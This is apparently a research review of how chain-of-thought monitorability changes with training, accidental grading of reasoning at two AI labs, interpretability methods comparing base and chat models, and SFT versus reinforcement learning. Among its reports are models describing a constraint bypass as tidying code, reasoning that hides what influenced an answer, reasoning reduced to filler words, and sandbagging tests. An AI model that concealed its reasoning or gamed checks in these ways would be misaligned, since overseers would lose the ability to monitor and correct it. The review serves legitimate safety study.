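| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0 to 300 | Further gain in steps 300 to 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
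| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably a little too high in every row, because the researchers took the best result from the period, and noise tends to inflate the best of several measurements. The differences between rows are more informative. Science data helped least, and Qwen3-4B became much less monitorable on code and sandbagging after training on it.

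Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.64 after 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and 600 more on instruction following, compared with 0.54 without instruction-following data. The smaller model's scores were 0.57 and 0.42. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may account for some of the difference.

Performance and monitorability were correlated positively for some subjects and negatively for others. The small model trained only on instruction following became more monitorable but lost a good deal of accuracy.

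Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. Versions with more predictable output tended to be more monitorable, perhaps because training had narrowed their reasoning to a few regular patterns. More monitorable versions also attended more to the prompt but, surprisingly, attended less to their reasoning when answering.

This casts doubt on the tests, because the researchers put the hints in the prompt. A model that attends more to its prompt may mention the hints more often without relying any more on its written reasoning. To check, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability scores generally followed the altered conclusion more closely. The smaller model showed this pattern in mathematics but not consistently elsewhere. All these quantities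 change together during training, so the correlations can't establish which of them makes a model easier to monitor.

In a further experiment, which trained the smaller model on mathematics data, raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but it varied how long a finished model thinks, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the length limit during training. A tight limit may teach a model to include only the steps that matter.

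Problem difficulty had a larger effect. Training on hard problems gave an average of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, perhaps because the model rarely earned a reward on the hard ones.

### Accidental scoring at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid rewarding models for the content of their reasoning, because a model rewarded for it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving better. In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had accidentally rewarded reasoning content during training. These errors serve as rough natural experiments, since nobody would deliberately train a flagship model this way to study the effects.

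In May 2026, OpenAI published an account of accidentally grading its models' chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, some of the language models that graded answers had also been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete training attempts. OpenAI found the error with a new system that scans training runs for it.

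OpenAI then looked for damage. It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference. Its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and found that various amounts of training did not change the properties it was tracking. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

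Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had seen a draft, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too narrow for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only in those. That would be 15 trajectories per million, far too few to show up in a comparison of graders. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning on every other subject stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

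The reviewer put the chance of this sort of suppression at about 3%. Whether such weak pressure could have an effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. The reviewer suspects even this small fraction might involve more training than most published experiments on the subject.

An earlier OpenAI experiment gives some support to both sides. Guan and colleagues trained a model the size of o4-mini to avoid three topics in its reasoning, including cheating on its reward. Scores dropped on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect the penalty had little effect because the topics rarely came up in training. This suggests that weak pressure may do little harm, but the result also shows that a narrow change can leave most test scores untouched. When they rewarded a model for obscuring its reasoning in general, the reasoning became drastically shorter,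 and some of it eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

### Accidental scoring at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a more extensive error in April 2026. The program that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases it passed the reasoning to a preference model. The affected episodes involved office work, a small set of science and engineering tasks, and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

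Anthropic says it doesn't know whether this significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The paraphrase test is only slightly reassuring. It covers mathematics and can detect hidden meaning in the reasoning, but it can't detect what the model has learned to leave out.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such technical error. An earlier one affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that someone who checked 100 random samples of what the reward program received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, a random set of 100 will contain no faulty ones only about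 once in 4,000 tries. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, and OpenAI made its own disclosure afterwards. Outsiders evidently have little chance of spotting these errors unless the developer looks for and reports them.

Both accidents lack a good comparison. Nobody has an otherwise identical Mythos Preview trained without the error. Comparing the affected subject areas with the others would help only partly, because models may reason differently about office work and mathematics even without the error. The percentages for the two companies are also a poor measure of how strong the pressure was, since a program that can see the reasoning may largely ignore it.

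Redwood doubts that the accidents were the main influence on either company's models. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't separate thinking sharply from answering. Rewards for the answer would then also shape the thinking. Developers also fine-tune new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any tendency to leave things out of the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges a chain of such training that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

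### GPT-6 Astra

After fairly steady results in 2025, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an expanded version of the same evaluations. These results come from ordinary conditions, in which the researchers did not encourage the model to evade the monitor.

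Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which left the monitor with little evidence. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap between the two models was smaller for longer ones.

Length didn't explain everything. In one test, researchers added a patient's own opinion to a prompt asking the model to predict a diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought revealed this influence less than Sol's did, and even the longer ones gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor given only the final answers did better with Astra.

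In the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround explicitly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment. It attributes most of the remaining gap in that test to the monitor's boundary between suspicious and innocent reasoning.

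Monitors given only actions and final answers did better overall with Astra than with Sol, but OpenAI cautions against treating every such gain as a real improvement. One gain depended mainly on two cases in which the monitor had misjudged Sol. A monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra.

Astra may write out less of its reasoning because it can do more without writing. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do far more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluations suggest that the tasks it can manage without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would take. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting without written reasoning, but the same ability lets Astra skip written steps at ordinary settings.

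The results don't show which part of Astra's development caused the change. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It also found that during reinforcement learning, Astra became better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, and improved more than earlier models had. This improvement was correlated with the ability to manage without written reasoning. But Astra and Sol are separate models that differ in more than one stage of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning as the tests on saved versions of o3 could.

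### Reports of internal loops

Some commentators suspect that the network's design has changed to one known as recurrent depth, in which the model runs some layers repeatedly before it picks the next token. This allows more steps of computation without more text.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, mentions OpenAI's use of recurrent depth and says some people have read too much into it. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately limited what outsiders can see of the model's output to improve its capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded by warning against a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

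In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Astra could still use recurrent depth and owe that control to something else. Without a clear statement from OpenAI, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth remain unconfirmed.

If the report is right, it weakens one reason to trust written reasoning. Anthropic argues that any reasoning a model leaves out of its text has to fit into single passes through the network, which limits how elaborate it can be. Loops would allow more steps in each pass. Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that this limit is already looser than it was for earlier models, whatever the cause. OpenAI is now investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text.

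## Which internal features set chat models apart from base models

A monitor that reads activations has to extract useful information from thousands of numbers at every text position. A network can represent more properties of a text than it has numbers per position, which researchers call superposition. It gives each property its own direction, a particular combination of many numbers, so a single number is rarely meaningful on its own. To find out what post-training adds to a model, researchers first have to separate out these directions, called features.

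### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of features from recorded activations. Given a list of activations h, it computes a strength for each feature i and then tries to rebuild h from those strengths:

strength f(i) = max(0, e(i) · h + b(i))

reconstruction = f(1) × d(1) + f(2) × d(2) + ...

Here e(i) and b(i) are learned numbers that detect the feature, and d(i) is its direction. Training lowers the sum of a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty:

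‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × (f(1) + f(2) + ...)

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Each active feature adds to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The autoencoder is therefore trained to rebuild each list of activations from only a few features.

Suppose each position has two activations and there are three features, with the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for cooking and (0.6, 0.8) for French cooking. The activations (3, 4) could be 3 of French plus 4 of cooking, or 5 of French cooking. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the single feature. This usually makes the result easier to read, but it can mislead because the network itself may represent French and cooking as separate properties.

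The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts where a feature activates strongly and guess what they have in common.

### An early attempt to read the reward

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for traces of the reward inside fine-tuned models. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that a model acquires during RLHF and helps it score well.

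Researchers trained three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a sentiment dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most, and compared the features for sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the features for "great" and "okay" became a positive score, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" a negative one. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the features and checked its predictions against the word ratings.

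The probes' ratings matched people's poorly. The rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and it was statistically significant for only one of the three models. For one model, the probe rated "precious" at −0.81, although people had given it 2.7. The probes still got the sign right for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones. For models trained by DPO to be either helpful or toxic, probes had the simpler task of distinguishing rewarded from unrewarded text and were right at least 99.8% of the time.

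These high figures are weak evidence of what RLHF taught the models. The researchers supplied the plus and minus signs themselves, and any decent language model represents the difference between "great" and "awful", because different words tend to follow them. The baseline for the sentiment task was an untrained probe. It would have been more informative to test the same probe on the model before RLHF, where it might have done just as well. When Marks and colleagues removed the features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model, by less in another and not at all in the third. So some of these features probably mattered a little, but the experiment can't show whether RLHF created them.

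### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder makes the missing comparison by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder receives the activations of both. It computes a single strength for each feature but learns two directions for it, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. Training lowers

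base error² + chat error² + λ × sum of f(i) × (‖d(i, base)‖ + ‖d(i, chat)‖)

where each error is the distance between real and rebuilt activations, and ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. If a feature is no use for rebuilding one model's activations, its direction for that model costs something and achieves nothing, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a score from 0 to 1:

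½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

Researchers usually call features that score above 0.9 chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those below 0.1 base-only. For example, an invented feature that is strong when the user has said something false might have a length of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Its score would be ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0), or 0.975, which makes it chat-only. With a base length of 1.8 it would score 0.55 and count as shared, and with a base length of 1.0 it would score 0.75 and fall in none of the three groups.

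Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared features pointed in much the same direction in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the chat model uses the concepts these features represent in a new way.

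On these figures, post-training left more than 99% of the dictionary in place. But the researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features, and say they picked the intelligible examples by hand. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things.

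### Artefacts of the sparsity penalty

Many of these features may not be unique to the chat model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

One source of error is shrinkage, which can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. In the base model, representing the concept fully adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the loss, while omitting it adds an error of only 0.4² = 0.16, so training omits it. In the chat model, omitting it would add an error of 1.0, so training keeps it at a reduced length. The relative norm is then 1, as if the base model lacked the concept entirely,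 instead of the true 0.8.

The other is splitting, where the crosscoder records a shared concept as one base-only and one chat-only feature. If a shared feature has length 1 in both models and a strength of 3, the penalty is λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ. Two separate features, one for each model, would have the same total penalty, 3λ + 3λ, so the penalty doesn't discourage splitting. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with nearly identical directions in their dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so the two models may represent a concept identically but use it on different occasions.

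To detect both problems, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could find in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also trained a second kind of crosscoder, called BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and instead keeps the features that contribute most, up to an average of 100 per position. Splitting a shared concept then uses two of those places instead of one, so training discourages it.

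The table shows how many features each crosscoder marked as specific to the more heavily trained model of a pair, and how many of those the researchers counted as false (a ratio above 0.6).

| Models compared | With the penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
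| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma, the corrected figure of 134 is under 0.2% of the 73,728 features in the dictionary. This figure depends on the cut-off of 0.9, so it is not the number of concepts that chat training added. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, 301 had ratios below 0.2, and 2,035 had ratios below 0.6. Many features are evidently present in both models but much stronger in one. For the crosscoder with the penalty, the corresponding figures were 13 and 982, so BatchTopK found more features that really were chat-only, even though it marked fewer as such.

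The original crosscoder used the same kind of penalty, so its 4,000 to 5,000 features for Claude's chat version probably include many false ones, though Minder and colleagues didn't test Claude. The three neat clusters are therefore weak evidence of a sharp division between the models.

### Features that remain

The chat-only features that survived in Gemma are much easier to interpret. Many respond to the kind of request the user has made, or to a reason the model might not be able to answer it. The table gives some of the researchers' test prompts, with the feature's highest strength on each.

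| Feature | Prompt with a strong response | Similar prompt with a weak response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the model's own experience | When were you scared? (57) | When are people scared? (16) |
| Information the model can't access | What is the current Gold price? (52) | What determines the current Gold price? (0) |
| Requests for detail | Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake. (82) | Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake. (0) |

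Other features respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text. Several features relate to refusal and have different triggers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks about stereotypes.

Training on what readers like would plausibly produce features of this kind, because an assistant that misjudges how long an answer the user wants will get a lower score. A base model, which only continues text such as web pages, has less use for this estimate. None of the listed features concerns whether the model's own answer is true or how the model reached it, but the list is only a selection from one layer, so such features may still exist.

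The researchers also tested whether some of the features affect the output by adding them to the activations while Gemma processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the dangerous-instructions feature added, the answer began with a refusal, on the grounds that cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions, but then gave some general information. With the stereotypes feature added at five times its normal maximum, the answer began with a warning that stereotypes are harmful and then discussed cheese. Both features can push the model towards a certain kind of opening, though the rest of the network partly corrected for this.

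### Where one speaker's turn ends

Chat software wraps each message in special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. About 40% of Gemma's chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. They account for 93% of the activity of the feature for detailed-answer requests, 97% for a feature that activates after a refusal, and 16% for the feature for false statements by the user.

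The markers are a useful place to store information about the request because they come after the user's message. Attention can gather the whole message there, and every token of the answer can then draw on the result. A base model has had little or no training on the markers, so the two models are bound to differ at those positions, whether or not the difference matters. This could also explain some of these features.

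To test whether it matters, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the two models. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, altered its activations, and passed them to the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's. On the second to tenth tokens of the answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. Using the chat model's activations only at the turn markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half, or slightly more.

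Much of what makes Gemma behave as a chat model therefore passes through a few positions. This experiment carried over everything the chat model had computed at the markers, including features it shares with the base model, so the result can't be attributed to the chat-only features alone. The two models also differ most at the start of an answer, where the gap on the early tokens was more than three times the average over the whole answer. This suggests that much of the difference lies in how the model frames its reply.

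### What a dictionary can miss

The dictionary explains the later parts of an answer less well. Giving the hybrid all the features closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens but only 59% over full answers. The BatchTopK crosscoder reproduces about 88% of the variation in the two models' activations, but transferring only the part of the chat model's activations that it missed closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than transferring the part it reproduced. Studying only the features therefore leaves out at least half of what distinguishes the chat model once an answer is under way.

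A feature may also be missing because the dictionary failed to learn it. BatchTopK favours shared features, because it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of features, which produced more chat-only features but also more false ones. The zeros for medical training and further reinforcement learning could therefore mean either that the crosscoder missed real changes or that training mostly reused existing features.

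A crosscoder also cannot show whether a chat-only feature is entirely new or an old one that has become active on different texts. Other designs try to address this by following a dictionary over time. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a dictionary for the model before fine-tuning and trains it further on the changed model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive snapshots from pretraining.

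The labels are also interpretations. The researchers label one of Gemma's refusal features as stereotypes in their figures but as requests for harmful instructions in their summary table. The cheese experiment supports the first label, and the second is probably a mistake, but a reader who saw only the table couldn't know that. Even a label that fits every example people have checked may fail on other texts.

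### The assistant direction

Looking for one specific thing instead of learning a whole dictionary can avoid some of these problems. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that corresponds to the helpful assistant, the character a chat model normally plays.

The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and asked it 240 questions in each role under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded the answers in which the tested model hadn't taken on the role. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the remaining answers to get one list of numbers per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The assistant axis is the average for the model as itself minus the average for the roles it fully played.

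As a check, they looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the assistant's own answers. It was similar to the axis (cosine similarity above 0.71 in all three models, where 1 means the same direction). Reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, with the assistant almost at the extreme, and bards and ghosts lay towards the other. However, the main role directions together account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary answers. The rest probably reflects the answer's topic and sentence structure.

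A ghost and a consultant also use different words, so averages over their answers will partly reflect vocabulary and tone. Moving the activations along the axis is a better test of whether the axis affects the character. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. After the activations were moved away from the assistant end, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. With the same change, Qwen in the role of a debugger gave its name as Alex Carter and listed more than a decade of experience. Moving the activations further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

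Prompts that assigned a harmful persona led to harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. Moving the models' activations towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

Lu and colleagues then tried a milder intervention that acts only when the model has moved too far from its usual character. It sets a minimum position on the axis and raises any activations that fall below it. With a minimum of 5, for example, it raises activations at 3 to 5 and leaves those at 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on these same measures, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

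Models also moved along the axis without any such prompting. In simulated conversations about coding or writing they stayed near the assistant end, but they drifted away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Harmful answers were more likely when models had drifted, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, but a model can drift without becoming harmful. For example, an angel persona is about as far from the assistant as a demon persona, but poses much less risk.

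Some of this structure seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues fed the tuned Gemma's answers to its base model and found nearly the same main role directions. Both models processed the same text, so the similarity shows that the base model represents the differences between roles, but not that it would produce them unprompted.

They also took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. For "I would describe myself as", it produced more words like "friendly" and "helpful". The direction therefore already represented a helpful human in the base models, and the association with being an AI apparently came later. This fits the elicitation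 theory, that post-training mostly amplifies existing behaviour. But the result concerns the character a model plays, and a model could keep that character while changing how it works out an answer.

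## How far supervised training and reinforcement learning change a model

The assistant's character seems to build on directions already in the base model. The superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023) extends this idea to all of post-training. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

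If the hypothesis is right, rewarding readable text changes how a model presents its answers but has little effect on how it reaches them. The hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence: that post-training adds little new knowledge or ability, that it changes little inside the network, and that it changes only the last steps before the output. Some of these could be true and others false. For example, a model could learn no new facts but reorganise how it retrieves the old ones, and a tiny change in the weights could switch on an ability that the base model almost never used.

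### Shared and specialised features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models imitated correct solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions, and a program checked only the final answer. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on a mathematics test and two tests in other subjects.

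| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (SciQ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |

Both methods improved mathematics, but SFT cost Qwen2.5-7B most of its measured common sense.

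Shi and colleagues then compared the models' features with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models at once. After either kind of training, most features were about equally strong in the tuned model and its base. SFT added many more features that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model and left a fair number of the base model's features almost unused, whereas reinforcement learning did little of either. The researchers found the same contrast when they fitted one crosscoder to the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together, and when they repeated the pairwise comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

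These crosscoders use the kind of sparsity penalty that produced many false model-specific features in Minder and colleagues' tests, so the number of specialised features is probably too high for both methods. The difference between the methods is more believable because both were analysed with the same penalty.

The experiment compares two realistic training recipes, but it can't show that the type of feedback alone caused the contrast between the SFT and reinforcement learning models. The SFT models also learned from another model's solutions, with a learning rate fifty times as high as in reinforcement learning.

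Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found, without using a dictionary, that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations much less than SFT did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method and compared versions that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Using random Wikipedia paragraphs, they measured whether paragraphs with similar activations in the original model still had similar activations after training. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning, which indicates fairly little change, and 0.56 after SFT.

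### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

In the three-answer example, the model began with probabilities of 0.20 for the clear right answer, 0.30 for the clear wrong one and 0.50 for the unreadable right one. Suppose training has to eliminate the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and strengthens the right ones. In the simplest case, it keeps their ratio, so the clear right answer ends at 0.29 and the unreadable one at 0.71. SFT on clear, right answers instead raises the clear right answer to 1.00.

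Both models now always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 1.61 after supervised fine-tuning. Staying close to the starting model has a drawback here, because the model trained with reinforcement learning still writes mostly unreadable answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers also compared four training methods on science questions. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used fixed texts from elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also trained the model away from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to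 the starting model, whether or not they also trained it away from wrong answers.

The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than whether the algorithm is SFT or reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment with images of digits, the model forgot less after SFT than after reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels as close as possible to what the model already predicted.

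Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot about other tasks. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models. Lambert's summary gives only the 96%, but the 71% is more relevant to language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Some models in that study moved further from their starting point without forgetting more.

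A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a small internal change. The similarity scores for the Wikipedia paragraphs are better evidence of how large the internal change is, though they come from one small model.

### Weights that appear not to move

Internal change can also be measured by comparing weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of released models before and after each training stage, and counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO, which the paper groups together in its main comparison, left 68.5 to 96.0% unchanged.

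One of these models is Tülu 3 70B, which switched from plain paragraphs to numbered points and bold labels after DPO. By this measure, DPO left 95.2% of its weights unchanged. A very visible change in style evidently doesn't require large changes to most of the weights.

The percentages depend on the threshold, however. The table compares the usual threshold with one a thousand times stricter.

| Model and training | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
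| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 70B, preference training (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training (DPO) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B, preference training (KTO, a relative of DPO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Rounding explains at least part of what remains. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02, and the same can happen at every later step.

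When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically but no longer had many unchanged weights. The researchers didn't retrain the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, so the size of the rounding effect in those models is unknown. The original finding is still evidence that the changes are small, but it is much weaker evidence that training changes only a special group of weights.

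Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such a group exists and call it a subnetwork. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding could also account for some of this overlap, because bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero, so weights that start out small would change more easily in every run. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only the subnetwork, with all other weights frozen, and got nearly the same model, as one would expect if the other weights would hardly have changed anyway.

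As in the work on forgetting, the choice of training text made a large difference. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 69 to 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged in Zephyr. Adding or removing a KL penalty had almost no effect on the share of weights left unchanged.

### Where in the network the change appears

Small changes could still all occur near the output, which would support the idea that training alters only the readout. To find where the changes occur, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a model's features through one training run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on mathematics. The reward was 1 if the model gave the right number inside an answer tag or a box, and 0 otherwise. They saved a copy every 50 steps up to step 600, giving 13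 versions including the starting one.

Du and colleagues pooled the activations from all 13 versions, trained a single sparse autoencoder on them and froze it. They then ran each version's activations through this fixed dictionary. They used one dictionary because separately trained ones would number their features arbitrarily, so feature 7 at the start of training would not correspond to feature 7 at the end. They define a feature's drift as its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start, so a feature that rose from 0.10 to 0.15 would have a drift of 0.05.

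They did this at five layers, using one fixed dictionary per layer. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Elsewhere the paper lists drifts as high as 0.81 for single features at layer 27. These are apparently on a different scale, so the increase from layer to layer is more informative than the values themselves.

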